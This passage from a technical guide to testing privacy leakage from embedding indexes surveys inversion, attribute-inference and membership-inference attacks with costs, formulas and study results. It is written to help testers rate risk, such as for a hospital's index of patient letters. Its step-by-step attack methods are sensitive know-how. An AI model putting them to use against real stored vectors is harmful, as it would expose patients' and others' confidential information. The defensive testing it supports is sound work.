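By 2026 many developers had moved on from the encoders in the 2023 study. In work published that November, Elaasar and Lopes adapted vec2text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, keeping GTR-base as a reference. They trained each inverter on a collection of 8.8 million web passages, truncated to at most 128 tokens each, and tested it on five kinds of English text. Each kind had 800 samples of 60 to 80 characters, roughly the length of a search query or a short sentence.

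| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The figures are exact matches, ignoring capital letters. "Instructions" here means the kind of request people type into a chatbot.

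These rates are lower than the 92% from 2023, but they aren't evidence that newer encoders leak less, because the attack also changed. GTR-base is the same encoder in both studies, yet its exact-match rate on Wikipedia text fell from 92.0% to 9.0%. The earlier inverter had trained on 32-token Wikipedia passages and ran for 50 rounds, searching over several guesses. The later one had trained on web passages, ran for at most five rounds, and did no such search. It also faced texts much shorter than most of those it had trained on, the kind of mismatch that sharply reduced recovery in the reproduction. A determined attacker would fix all of this, so the 2026 rates are better read as a minimum for what such an attacker could recover.

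The ranking of encoders by how easily they can be inverted is also unreliable. GTR-base was easier to invert than OpenAI's encoder in 2023 but harder in 2026. Elaasar and Lopes warn against treating their ranking as general, and it is a poor basis for choosing an encoder for privacy.

The 47.4% exact-match rate for health-related instructions has the most obvious privacy implications, but it also needs the most careful interpretation. The samples are questions containing words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not patient records. Many follow a few patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of...", which an inverter can learn. The result therefore applies better to a health chatbot's query log than to a hospital's letters. Inexact reconstructions can also reveal sensitive information. For one question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults, the reconstruction was about the symptoms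 and treatment of type 2 diabetes. It scores zero on exact match but still reveals the illness.

Code was recovered least accurately, which matters for services like Cursor that store embeddings of customers' code. A Python function that adds two numbers came back with renamed variables and a last line that wouldn't run. But Elaasar and Lopes tested only snippets of one or two lines and say the result is not a general guarantee for code. They didn't check whether identifiers or secret keys were recovered, and a thief could use a key even if the recovered code didn't run.

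The whole study has other limits. The researchers trained each inverter only once and gave no error margins. With 800 samples, the random choice of texts alone gives the 47.4% figure a margin of about 3.5 points either way, and a second training run could move it further. The researchers tested no recent open encoders and did not count how many names, numbers or other sensitive items were recovered. They also ran no control in which the inverter worked without the right vector, so some of the score on formulaic questions may come from guesswork.

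Training the inverter and corrector for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five high-end graphics processors, or 308 processor-hours. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that's about $600, before OpenAI's charges for encoding. The attacker pays this once per encoder and can then use the inverter on any database of that encoder's vectors. Running it took about four seconds per text on one processor, so 400,000 vectors would take about 19 days, or two days on ten processors. For text-embedding-ada-002, the attacker doesn't need to train an inverter, because the 2023 one is free to download.

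*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) aims to remove a weakness of this attack, the need to train a separate inverter for each encoder. That need gives little protection to organisations using a popular encoder, because an attacker can train one inverter and use it against many victims.

### What a tester should copy

These studies are more useful for designing a test than for supplying a figure to quote. A tester who wants to rate the hospital's index of 400,000 patient letters should begin with the hospital's own letters, since recovery varied fivefold between kinds of text in the 2026 test. To avoid exposing anyone, the tester can follow the clinical-notes experiment by replacing the real names, dates of birth and record numbers with invented ones, then encoding the altered letters exactly as the live system would. The tester should then train two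 inverters, one on public text to represent an outsider, and one on letters like the hospital's to represent an insider or an intruder who found some records with their text attached. Neither training set should include the test letters.

The test pieces have to be the same length as the ones the system stores. If its software cuts letters into 200-token pieces, the released inverters are unsuitable, because they stop at 128 tokens and do badly on lengths they weren't trained on. Training one for 200 tokens takes a few days on hardware like that of Elaasar and Lopes. Query logs need their own test, because queries are much shorter and probably much easier to recover.

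The amount of computation used during the attack affects the result as much as any other factor. On 32-token texts from OpenAI's older encoder, adding the search raised exact match from 14.8% to 60.9% with the same trained models. A tester should use 50 rounds with the search if the budget allows, and report the settings with the score. Seputis and colleagues found that extra rounds generally improve the result more than a wider search does, so a tester short on time should prioritize rounds.

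A control run measures how much of the score comes from the vectors. The tester pairs each letter with another letter's vector, then inverts and scores the vectors as before. The control is needed because hospital letters share phrases such as "Thank you for referring this patient", and an inverter trained on similar letters will write them whatever vector it receives. The tester counts only recovery above the control score as leakage.

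The report should include BLEU, but the risk tier should depend on how many sensitive items, such as names, diagnoses, drugs and record numbers, the attack recovered correctly. The two measures can differ widely. When Li and colleagues reran the older word-set attacks, one scored a token F1 of around 40 on casual conversations but recovered under 1% of the named people, places and organisations. It mostly found words like "the" and "I". GEIA recovered about 40% of the names in the same conversations but only about 15% in sentences from Wikipedia. For one question about the population of Fresno, it usually recovered the question but not the city's name. The report should count near misses such as "Arpson" separately, since an attacker may be able to correct them.

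If a tester inverts the embeddings of 300 letters and recovers no full names, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three (3/300). In an index of 400,000 letters, that would be 4,000 letters with a recoverable name. This limit applies only to the attack the tester ran, and a larger inverter might recover names that this one missed.

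## Testing text recovery when the attacker has few pairs or none

Anyone who can query the encoder can make pairs of texts and vectors cheaply, so stored vectors can be at risk even if no outsider has texts paired with them. Earlier attacks needed between 8,000 and 5 million pairs, according to *LAGO* (2025), which adapts inversion to languages with little data. At the 2023 price of OpenAI's encoder, encoding 5 million passages of 32 tokens costs about $16. With an open encoder, the attacker pays only for computing time.

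A lack of pairs therefore protects an organisation mainly when its encoder is private. It may also deter an attacker who wants only a few texts and doesn't want to spend days training an inverter. Since 2025, researchers have published attacks for both cases. These attacks need less than vec2text but recover less text.

### About a thousand pairs

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, cut the number of pairs to about 1,000 by separating the work of writing text from the work of interpreting the victim's vectors:

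1. The attacker takes an open encoder and trains a decoder (a model that writes text) to turn that encoder's vectors back into words. This uses 150,000 public texts, takes about three hours on one graphics processor and doesn't involve the victim.
2. The attacker obtains up to 1,000 texts with the vectors that the victim's encoder gives them, and encodes the same texts with the open encoder.
3. The attacker fits a matrix W that converts the victim's vectors into the open encoder's vectors.
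4. The attacker multiplies each stolen vector by W and gives the result to the decoder.

The third step is ordinary least squares:

W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

Matching rows of E_V and E_A hold the victim's and the attacker's vectors for the same text. The formula gives the matrix W that minimizes the total squared distance between the converted vectors and the attacker's own. If the victim's encoder produced the same numbers as the attacker's in a different order, W would reorder them to match.

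With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN reached a ROUGE-L of about 41 on two OpenAI encoders, text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-large. Vec2text, trained on the same number of pairs, scored between 10 and 17 on four open encoders. ALGEN's decoder scored only 54 on the vectors it was trained to decode, so a better decoder would probably recover more text.

Two of ALGEN's results are less impressive than they look. With a single pair, the attack had a ROUGE-L of 10, which Chen and colleagues call partly successful, but random vectors scored 7. The score of 41 comes from test texts in the same web collection as the decoder's training texts. On web passages from MS MARCO, the score for text-embedding-ada-002 was 24 with a decoder trained on MS MARCO and 19 with one trained on other web text.

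Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN among the attacks that query the encoder, but its fitting step uses only texts and their vectors. A thousand leaked records that include both would work just as well, even if the encoder were private. An organisation that relies on a private encoder for protection should therefore look for places where text and vectors are stored together, such as a test environment or an old export.

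The attack sometimes recovers the right meaning in the wrong language. It reconstructed a French sentence about an organic compound containing only carbon as "a chemical compound composed of carbon". This scores as a near-total failure on word overlap, so a tester with French records should translate the reconstructions before scoring them.

### No pairs, but an encoder to query

ZSInvert, a method from Zhang and colleagues, needs only the stolen vector and query access to the encoder. To keep the text readable, a language model proposes the 30 most likely next tokens for each of 30 partial texts. The attacker encodes all 900 candidates, keeps the 30 whose vectors are closest to the stolen one, and repeats this until the text is long enough. The attacker then runs the search again, asking the language model for sentences similar to the first result, and a correction model merges the attempts.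 Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model on 400 documents and the vectors of one encoder, and it also improved the results for three other encoders.

On 32-token passages from MS MARCO, ZSInvert reached a token F1 between 50 and 60 on all four encoders. Vec2text had reached 99 on Wikipedia texts of that length embedded with GTR-base. But ZSInvert's score hardly changed with length, staying between 48 and 53 for passages of 16 to 128 tokens. Storing text in longer pieces may therefore protect its exact wording better than its general content.

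The method is slow. One passage took 90 seconds on one graphics processor, so 400,000 hospital letters would take about 14 months even if each were that short. Each round takes 28,800 encoder queries to score 900 candidates for each of 32 tokens, and the researchers ran nine rounds. At that rate, twenty passages would take more queries than building vec2text's training set.

But an attacker who can query the encoder can search the stolen vectors first, for example by encoding "cancer diagnosis" and ranking the vectors by similarity, and then invert only the closest matches. Inverting the 50 closest would take little more than an hour.

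Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, reduce the number of queries by making pairs during the attack. A language model again proposes the next tokens, but the attacker first encodes the candidates with a local encoder and sends only the promising ones to the victim's encoder. Each reply adds a pair, and the attacker uses all the pairs so far to update a map from the local vectors to the victim's:

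W_t = (Eᵀ E + λI)⁻¹ Eᵀ Ẽ

Each row of E is the local vector of a candidate, and the same row of Ẽ is the vector that the victim's encoder returned for it. W_t is the map after step t, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty, weighted by λ, on large numbers in the map. If each vector were a single number, and local values of 1 and 2 matched victim values of 2 and 4, least squares would give a map of 10/5 = 2. With λ at 0.1, the setting Kim and colleagues use, the map would be 10/5.1, or about 1.96.

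The penalty matters most at the start. In the first step, the attacker sends 150 candidates to the victim's encoder, but each local vector has 768 numbers, so infinitely many maps would fit those pairs perfectly. The penalty favors a map with small coefficients, which is less likely to make large errors on new candidates.

Zero2Text then scores every candidate, including those it never sent. The score adds the language model's rating to the similarity between the candidate's mapped vector and the stolen vector. The method gives the similarity more weight as the map's predictions improve, so early errors in the map affect the score less. The process takes about 2,180 queries per text.

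Kim and colleagues compared the methods on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, giving ALGEN and vec2text 1,000 pairs made from unrelated web text. BLEU-2 is a version of BLEU that counts only single words and two-word sequences.

| Method | ROUGE-L, web passages | BLEU-2, web passages | ROUGE-L, medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero2Text | 25.6 | 17.1 | 25.6 |
| ALGEN | 13.7 | 1.9 | 14.2 |
| Vec2text with 50 rounds and search | 8.3 | 2.8 | 8.5 |

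A text can score several points by chance, because some common words will match whatever the vector contains. As a baseline, the researchers added random perturbations to the medical vectors, and Zero2Text still scored 9.7. Vec2text scored only 8.5 with 1,000 pairs, so it recovered essentially nothing.

That collapse results from the 1,000-pair limit. When trained on millions of pairs for the same encoder, vec2text exactly recovered up to 47.4% of the short texts that Elaasar and Lopes tried. An attacker who can query the encoder can collect that many pairs too. Zero2Text uses fewer queries than building vec2text's usual 5 million training pairs only when the attacker steals no more than about 2,300 texts. It is mainly useful against a small number of vectors, or against an encoder whose operator would notice millions of requests.

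In one example from the study, Zero2Text recovers text from the vector of a passage about BACnet, a standard for connecting equipment in buildings. An open encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, produced the vector.

| | Excerpt |
|---|---|
| Original | "a data communication protocol mainly used in the building automation and HVAC industry" |
| Zero2Text | "This is a BACnet protocol, used in building automation systems for communication between devices" |

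The reconstruction gets the protocol's name, purpose and industry right, but it omits heating and ventilation and adds that the protocol is the most widely used in its field. ALGEN's attempt described a storage unit and never mentioned BACnet. By a word count, the full Zero2Text reconstruction scores about 44 on ROUGE-L, much better than the method's average of 23 on passages from this encoder.

### Pairs in advance, no queries afterwards

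Xiao's masked diffusion method needs 2 million pairs beforehand and a separate model for each encoder. It is sometimes grouped with attacks that use few pairs or none because it needs no queries after the theft. The model starts with every word hidden and uses the stolen vector to adjust its internal calculations at each layer.

The method would do little against a private encoder, because outsiders couldn't make the text-embedding pairs it needs. Xiao's post about the method leads with 81.3% token accuracy, but that is a training figure, so a tester should quote the 13.1% exact-match rate instead.

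### No pairs and no access to the encoder

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has stolen vectors from an unknown encoder, cannot query it and has no pairs. The attacker knows only that the originals are text in a particular language. Their method, vec2vec, translates the stolen vectors into the space of an encoder the attacker controls, where the attacker can use other tools to read them.

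This is possible because different encoders tend to agree about which texts are similar, even though their numbers have nothing in common. Two maps of the same country, drawn without place names and with north in different directions, could be matched in a similar way from the distances between towns. Vec2vec passes each vector through a shared internal space and trains the translator on this objective:

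minimise over the translator, maximise over the discriminators: L_adv + λ_gen (λ_rec L_rec + λ_CC L_CC + λ_VSP L_VSP)

The λ values set how much each term counts. The terms are:

- **L_adv, adversarial:** networks called discriminators learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
- **L_rec, reconstruction:** a vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own space should return unchanged.
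- **L_CC, cycle consistency:** a vector translated into the other encoder's space and back should also return unchanged.
- **L_VSP, vector space preservation:** two vectors should be as similar after translation as before it.

With the adversarial term alone, a translator could put medical texts where sports texts belong, as long as the vectors as a whole looked genuine. The other terms penalize such mix-ups. For one pair of encoders, removing either the cycle term or the preservation term cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

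Jha and colleagues tested matching by translating a vector and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors belonged to the same text. With a million training vectors from each encoder, made from different passages, the nearest vector was the correct match for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the pair of encoders. On clinical records, which differed from the training text, the share fell to between 1% and 60% for encoders built on different base models.

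Translated vectors can still reveal what a text is about. One test compared each tweet's vector with the vectors of 19 topic names and took the closest. The topic was right for 24% to 38% of tweets. Using a single encoder throughout gave about the same accuracy, so translation reduced accuracy little and the test itself was crude. A test on clinical records took the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if at least one applied to the patient. For encoders built on different base models, the test succeeded for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% when the attacker had the right encoder.

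They also ran ZSInvert on the translated vectors of 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. For the best of many encoder pairs, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about 80% of the emails. An email to someone called John about trades was reconstructed as "future transactions may await John G".

The number of stolen vectors matters a great deal:

| Stolen vectors used for training | Correct matches among 8,192 |
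|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

The hospital's 400,000 letters would be more than enough by this measure, while a small archive would be much safer.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) reduces the computation further. The method groups each set of vectors into 20 clusters, then pairs clusters across the two sets so that the similarities among clusters in one set match those in the other as closely as possible. It then fits and refines a rotation from one space to the other. With about 26,000 vectors from each encoder, it matched 96% to 100% of texts correctly in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar tested only the matching and did not reconstruct any text.

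In both studies, the two encoders' training vectors came from different texts in the same collection of search questions and Wikipedia passages, an advantage a real thief might not have. A thief with vectors of clinical letters would have to align them with vectors of whatever medical text is public, and the two sets would match less closely. A tester can measure the effect by training the translator on the organisation's own vectors and on public text that an outsider could get.

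Keeping an encoder private may also protect its vectors less than it seems to. Three of the encoders Jha and colleagues tested share the base model BERT, and vectors from one could often be matched with another's without translation. Many private encoders are open models with extra training, so their vectors might still be readable with the open original. The study didn't test a company's adapted copy, but a tester can do so in an afternoon by searching the private vectors with queries encoded with the open model.

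### What each attack still needs

| Method | Pairs needed beforehand | Queries per text during the attack | Stolen vectors needed | Usable against a private encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | Millions | Up to 3,200 | One | No |
| Masked diffusion | 2 million | None | One | Only if 2 million pairs leak |
| ALGEN | About 1,000 | None | One | Yes, if about 1,000 pairs leak |
| ZSInvert | None | About 260,000 over nine rounds | One | No |
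| Zero2Text | None | About 2,180 | One | No |
| Vec2vec | None | None | About 50,000 | Yes |

"Private" here means that no outsider can get vectors out of the encoder. A customer who can upload documents and export the resulting vectors can make pairs of text and vectors, so the encoder is no longer private. Exact similarity scores can have the same effect, since an attacker can use them to rebuild vectors.

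Recovery risk is therefore lowest when the collection is small, the encoder is private and not close to an open one, and no pairs have leaked. A shortage of pairs doesn't protect an organisation that uses a popular commercial encoder.

### When part of a text is enough

A partial reconstruction can disclose some secrets but not others. One Enron email in the tests by Zhang and colleagues congratulated someone on a promotion to MD. ZSInvert's version began "Dear congratulations regarding promotion" and mentioned "MD", which would be enough to reveal the promotion before the company announced it. Partial recovery of a password or an account number would not be enough, because a thief needs every character.

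On text-embedding-ada-002, ALGEN's overall F1 score for names and other specific items was 22 out of 100, with 34 for organisations, 16 for countries and cities, 15 for numbers and 14 for dates. A thief would learn which company a memo is about more often than when a meeting will take place.

The highest leakage figures come from a lenient test. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model whether each reconstructed email leaked "any information" about the original, and it answered yes for 82% to 92% of them, depending on the encoder. The encoder with the 92% rate had the lowest token F1, 22. A reconstruction could count as a leak by getting only the subject right, so the figure doesn't mean that 92% of the reconstructions revealed confidential information.

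For some records, though, the topic is the confidential part. If the hospital's index stores each vector beside a patient number, a thief with the appointments list already knows who the patient is, so the reconstruction only has to reveal the illness. A tester should therefore judge the reconstruction together with what else a thief would have.

These methods also add false details, as Zero2Text did with BACnet. Checking a guess against the stolen vector requires access to the encoder, so an attacker who relies on leaked pairs or translation can't do it. Some stolen letters would be reconstructed with the wrong illness, and a blackmailer or an insurer might still act on that error.

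A stricter test than the yes-or-no question would show a clinician only the reconstructions and ask which illness each patient has. Some of the reconstructions would come from swapped vectors, as a control. The share of letters whose diagnosis the attack disclosed would be the clinician's rate of correct answers on the other reconstructions minus the rate on the controls.

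## Testing what attributes and membership the vectors reveal

An attacker who wants one fact about each person in a database may not need to recover the original text. An insurer looking for applicants with diabetes, for example, needs only a yes or no for each record. That is one bit, far less information than the wording of a sentence contains. Attribute inference can therefore succeed even when an inversion attack on the same vectors fails, so a failed inversion attack doesn't by itself justify a low risk rating.

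### Training a classifier on labelled vectors

The usual attack is ordinary machine learning:

1. The attacker gets some vectors for which they already know the attribute, such as those of fifty patients with diabetes and fifty without.
2. They train a small classifier on those vectors. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results.
3. They run the classifier on the rest of the stolen vectors.

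The attacker does not need to query the encoder if the labelled vectors come from the stolen database. For example, a clerk who can export the index and knows a hundred patients' diagnoses could try the attack even if the hospital keeps its encoder private.

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, made the first systematic study of such attacks. They examined whether a simple classifier could identify a sentence's author from its embedding. They chose 100 to 800 authors from a collection of books, trained the classifier on 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each, and tested it on 250 others per author. As a baseline, they trained a neural network on the plain text of the same labelled sentences. Counting an answer as right if the true author was among the top five guesses, the classifier was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate with the best embeddings as the baseline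 was, or as it was with other kinds of embedding.

The best embeddings came from encoders trained to place neighbouring sentences close together. Neighbouring sentences in a book have the same author, so this training groups sentences by author as a side effect. Today's search encoders also train on pairs of related texts, so they may pick up whatever else the paired texts have in common. In the authorship test, the classifier may have partly recognised books rather than writing styles, because sentences from one novel share characters and places.

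The same procedure works on other kinds of input. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) describes small classifiers that predict a speaker's gender, age, accent and profession from an embedding of 192 numbers, and averages the predictions for speakers with several recordings. An attacker could also average predictions for a patient who has ten letters in an index, so a test on single letters may understate the risk.

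Vectors reveal some attributes only weakly. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the race recorded in a patient's file could be predicted from vectors that a language model computed while summarising hospital notes. They trained classifiers on 20,000 records and tested them on 2,500, with five racial categories of equal size, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. A simple classifier using the average of the model's token vectors, which resembles an ordinary embedding, was right about 32% of the time, clearly better than guessing.

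### Comparing a vector with candidate attributes

An attacker with no labelled vectors can use the encoder itself. They write down the possible values of the attribute, encode each one, and pick the value whose vector lies closest to the stolen vector e:

v̂ = arg max over candidates v of cos(φ(v), e)

Suppose a stolen letter has the vector (2, 2, 1), and the candidate diagnoses are "asthma" at (1, 2, 2), "fracture" at (2, −1, 2) and "migraine" at (−2, 1, 2). The cosine similarities are 0.89, 0.44 and 0, so the attacker picks asthma. A search does the same calculation, with the letter as the query and the diagnoses as the documents.

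Zhu, Shao and colleagues tested this on the open encoder BGE-Large-en in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models* (2024). They also tested an indirect attack for encoders that reject very short inputs such as "asthma". The attacker first reconstructs the text, then uses a different encoder to compare the reconstruction with the candidates. The last column gives the best result for the indirect attack.

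| Attribute | Source | Average words | Accuracy from the vector | Accuracy from a reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Wikipedia biographies | 22 | 95% | 94% |
| Occupation | Wikipedia biographies | 22 | 95% | 94% |
| Date of birth | Wikipedia biographies | 22 | 74% | 76% |
| Outcome of triage | Emergency department notes | 54 | 54% | 52% |
| Blood pressure | Emergency department notes | 54 | 43% | 25% |
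| Legal term | EU court texts | 119 | 76% | 55% |
| Criminal charge | US criminal cases | 181 | 72% | 53% |

Zhu and colleagues don't report how often a guess made without the embeddings would be right, which makes several rows hard to interpret. If half the patients had the same triage outcome, always guessing that outcome would score 50%, and the attack's 54% would be barely better. The 95% figures come from biographies, which usually state a person's nationality and occupation.

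The results for criminal charges are more useful to a rater. Reconstructions of these long texts contained only about a third of the original words, yet direct comparison picked the right charge 72% of the time. As with ZSInvert, length protected the wording more than the content. The same comparison gave weaker results on translated vectors in the vec2vec experiments, as the previous section described.

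An attacker can also reconstruct a text and read the facts from it. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* includes a test on the first sentences of clinical notes, in which the attacker has 4,000 leaked pairs of texts and embeddings but no access to the encoder. The attacker adds a small adapter to an open encoder and trains it on the leaked pairs to imitate the victim's encoder, then trains a decoder, mostly on public text that the imitation has encoded. The baseline is a decoder trained on the leaked pairs alone.

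| Fact recovered | Baseline | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 8% | 99% |
| Sex | 95% | 99% |
| Disease | 19% | 79% |
| Symptom | 22% | 79% |
| Medical history | 17% | 65% |

The baseline is a weaker attack rather than random guessing. It got the patient's sex right 95% of the time while getting almost everything else wrong, so the transfer attack's 99% for sex is little evidence of how well it works. Its 99% for age is more serious, but many of these notes open with a formula such as "59 year-old male with a history of", and the leaked pairs came from the same kind of note. A vector for a whole letter would probably reveal less.

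### How often a flag is right

An accuracy figure can mislead when the attribute is rare. Suppose a classifier for some illness has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of the people who have it, and 95% specificity, meaning that it clears 95% of those who don't. Suppose also that 1% of people have the illness. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have it and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. Only 95 of the 590 flagged patients have the illness:

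95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

The classifier labels 95% of the patients correctly. One that flagged nobody would label 99% correctly and reveal nothing. A tester should therefore report what share of flagged people would have the attribute if it were as common as it is in reality. A test set with equal groups, like the one Liu and colleagues used, doesn't measure this.

An attacker can still do harm with guesses that are right only 16% of the time. That is sixteen times the rate in the whole population, which is enough for a fraudster sending fake treatment offers, because a wrong guess wastes only one email. The attack would also falsely label 495 people.

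The flags also become more reliable if the attacker knows more. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the illness, 89% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Flagging two letters about the same patient would raise the 16% to 78% if the classifier's errors on them were independent. In practice the errors would be related, so the rise would be smaller.

An attacker can also use only some of the flags. Most classifiers produce a score, and flags on the fifty patients with the highest scores are usually more accurate than the full set of 590. The hospital's tester should check the accuracy of the top fifty separately.

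### If the leak is the function

One objection is that none of this is a defect, because search depends on it. A doctor looking for letters about diabetes needs them to have similar vectors, and an encoder that hid the diagnosis would be useless for that search. The same similarity lets anyone holding the vectors find those letters.

The text also reveals these attributes. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2022), in *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing*, cite work from 2002 that predicted an author's gender with about 80% accuracy from simple features of the writing. *Stop Tracking Me!* (2026) concerns attackers who give a language model a person's posts and ask it for that person's age, location and gender. When Liu and colleagues ran a classifier on human-written hospital summaries, it identified the recorded race 29.8% of the time, nearly as often as from the averaged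 vectors.

The objection is correct, but it supports a higher rating for the vectors. If the vectors have to carry the diagnosis, then someone who isn't allowed to read the letters shouldn't have the vectors either. The vectors shouldn't be rated higher than the letters, though, because anyone with the text and the encoder can compute the vector, so it can't reveal more about a patient than the text does.

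Removal is more promising for attributes that the search doesn't need. Song and Raghunathan tried adversarial training, in which a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from each vector while the encoder learns to make it fail:

minimise over the encoder φ, maximise over the adversary A: λ log P_A(s | φ(x)) − log P_φ(x | x′)

Here s is the attribute of text x, and x′ is a neighbouring text. The first term is high when the adversary predicts the attribute well. The second falls as the encoder gets better at matching x with its neighbour, and λ sets the weight given to privacy relative to that ability. Authorship inference fell by 80%, while scores on four language benchmarks stayed roughly level. The same technique cut word recovery by only 30% and lowered the benchmark scores more. This fits the objection, since an encoder needs information about a text's words far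 more than information about its author.

Liu and colleagues found that such a fix may protect less than it seems to. They trained their model to hide race in the vector for the last token of its input, and accuracy at predicting race from that vector fell from about 23% to 20.3%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Accuracy on the averaged vector from the same model stayed around 32%. When they targeted the averaged vector directly, accuracy was still 31% for the best version. After further training, a neural classifier's accuracy on the last-token vector rose from 20.6% to 22.8%, although the margins of error overlap.

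Liu and colleagues also tried editing the finished vectors without retraining the model. The best edit brought a simple classifier down to 20.5% and left a neural one at 21.2%. They count the 21.2% as remaining leakage, but with 2,500 test records the margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, so it could be chance.

An organisation can only remove attributes that it has named in advance and has labels for. Removing authorship, for example, does not hide religion or pregnancy. After retraining the encoder, the organisation also has to re-encode every document and delete the old vectors, including those in backups.

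### Finding out whether a record is in the index

Membership inference can expose someone without recovering any text. If an index holds only letters from an HIV clinic, learning that it includes a person's letter suggests they are a patient there. The attacker usually needs the document itself or a close guess at its contents. A former partner might have a copy of a letter, or a competitor might have a draft contract.

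Song and Raghunathan studied a different kind of membership, whether a text had been in the encoder's training data. They measured the attacker's advantage, the share of members flagged minus the share of non-members flagged, so guessing scores 0. The advantage stayed below 0.1 for most pairs of sentences and reached about 0.3 for whole books with unusual wording. This matters to the hospital only if someone trained the encoder on its letters.

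An attacker can tell much more easily whether a document is in a search index if the system shows similarity scores. The attacker submits the document as a query. If the index holds the same text in a single piece, and the encoder treats queries and documents alike, the top score is 1. If the document isn't there, the top score belongs to the most similar other document.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, found that a query's similarities to the documents in a collection roughly follow a bell curve, apart from the score of the target. The highest of n such scores should be near

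μ + σ √(2 ln n)

where μ is the average similarity and σ the standard deviation. With 400,000 letters, an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, this gives 0.55, so a top score of 0.95 would be a strong sign that the letter is there. Hospital letters may fit the curve less well than the published papers Choi and colleagues tested, because follow-up letters about one patient are often nearly identical. An attacker can allow for this by submitting invented letters and seeing how high they score.

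Operators can use the same calculation to spot the attack. Choi and colleagues' defence withholds the best match whenever its score is suspiciously high. This might also hide a letter from a doctor who searches for it by pasting in one of its paragraphs.

Hiding the scores doesn't remove the risk if a language model answers from the documents. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a RAG system five ordinary-sounding questions about a document and checked whether the answers followed from its contents. They report an AUC of up to 0.991, against 0.915 for an earlier method. AUC is the chance that an attack scores a document in the collection higher than one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Base rates matter here too, so an attacker who tries a thousand names to find the one patient in the index will get false alarms even with an excellent AUC.

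The attack also depends on the search step finding the target. *ImageAuditor* (2026), a study of image collections, separates the chance that the system retrieves the target from how clearly retrieval changes the output. Suppose the system retrieves a stored document for 60% of the attacker's queries, and the attacker's test recognises 90% of those cases but gives a false alarm on 5% of the rest. With one query per document, the attacker detects 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56% of the stored documents. Better-aimed queries would raise that figure, so a tester should try several for each document.

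Adding random noise to the scores is a more formal remedy. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the probability of each possible output. The limit depends on a number ε, where smaller values give more privacy, and a small allowance δ for failure. The noise has standard deviation Δ√(2 ln(2/δ))/ε, where Δ is the most that replacing one record can change the scores. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so Δ is 2 for one search. With ε at 1 and δ at one in 100,000, the standard deviation is about 10, far too much for the scores to be useful. With ε at 100 and the same δ, it would be about 0.1, which might leave a rough ranking but would guarantee almost no privacy.

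### What the pattern of results reveals

A host may be able to infer attributes without seeing any vectors or scores. Some systems encrypt the vectors, queries and documents, but the server still sees which record numbers each search returns. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, built an attack called SAGE on that information. Records about the same subject tend to come back together, so the attacker links each pair of records with a weight:

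searches that returned both / searches that returned either

If two searches returned both records and a third returned only record 2, the weight of the link between them is 2/3. The attacker then looks for groups of strongly linked records. An attacker who knows roughly what share of patients each department treats can label the groups by matching them to departments by size. Another way to label them is to use a few records whose labels are already known.

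SAGE identified the category of 66.9% of the records in a test on news articles in four categories, using only estimated proportions. This was 21.8 points above the best earlier method. It also identified the subject of 68.1% of the searches. Given the true labels of 1% of the records, its accuracy ranged from 28% to 84% across four collections of text and images. The attack needs many searches over the same records, and its results from proportions alone varied widely between runs.

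The hospital's host could therefore use a log that lists only record numbers to infer which patients are probably in cardiology and what staff are searching for. Encrypting the record numbers doesn't prevent this if the same record always gets the same encrypted number. A tester can run the grouping step on a month of the hospital's own logs and compare the groups with the hospital's departments.

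## Checking page images, faces and a model's internal states

The tests described so far apply to systems that store one vector for each piece of text. AI systems also store and send other numerical forms of their inputs (intermediate representations), and several of these contain far more numbers per document than an embedding does. An assessor who tests only the text embeddings may miss the part of the system that leaks most.

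### Search indexes with a thousand vectors per page

Searching extracted text works badly for documents whose meaning depends on layout, such as forms, tables and slides. Some newer search systems so encode an image of the whole page, dividing it into small squares called patches and storing one vector for each. *Beyond the Grid* (2026) traces this design to ColBERT, a text search system that stores a vector for every token, and to ColPali, which applied the idea to page images.

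To score a page, the system finds the page vector that best matches each query vector and adds up those best matches:

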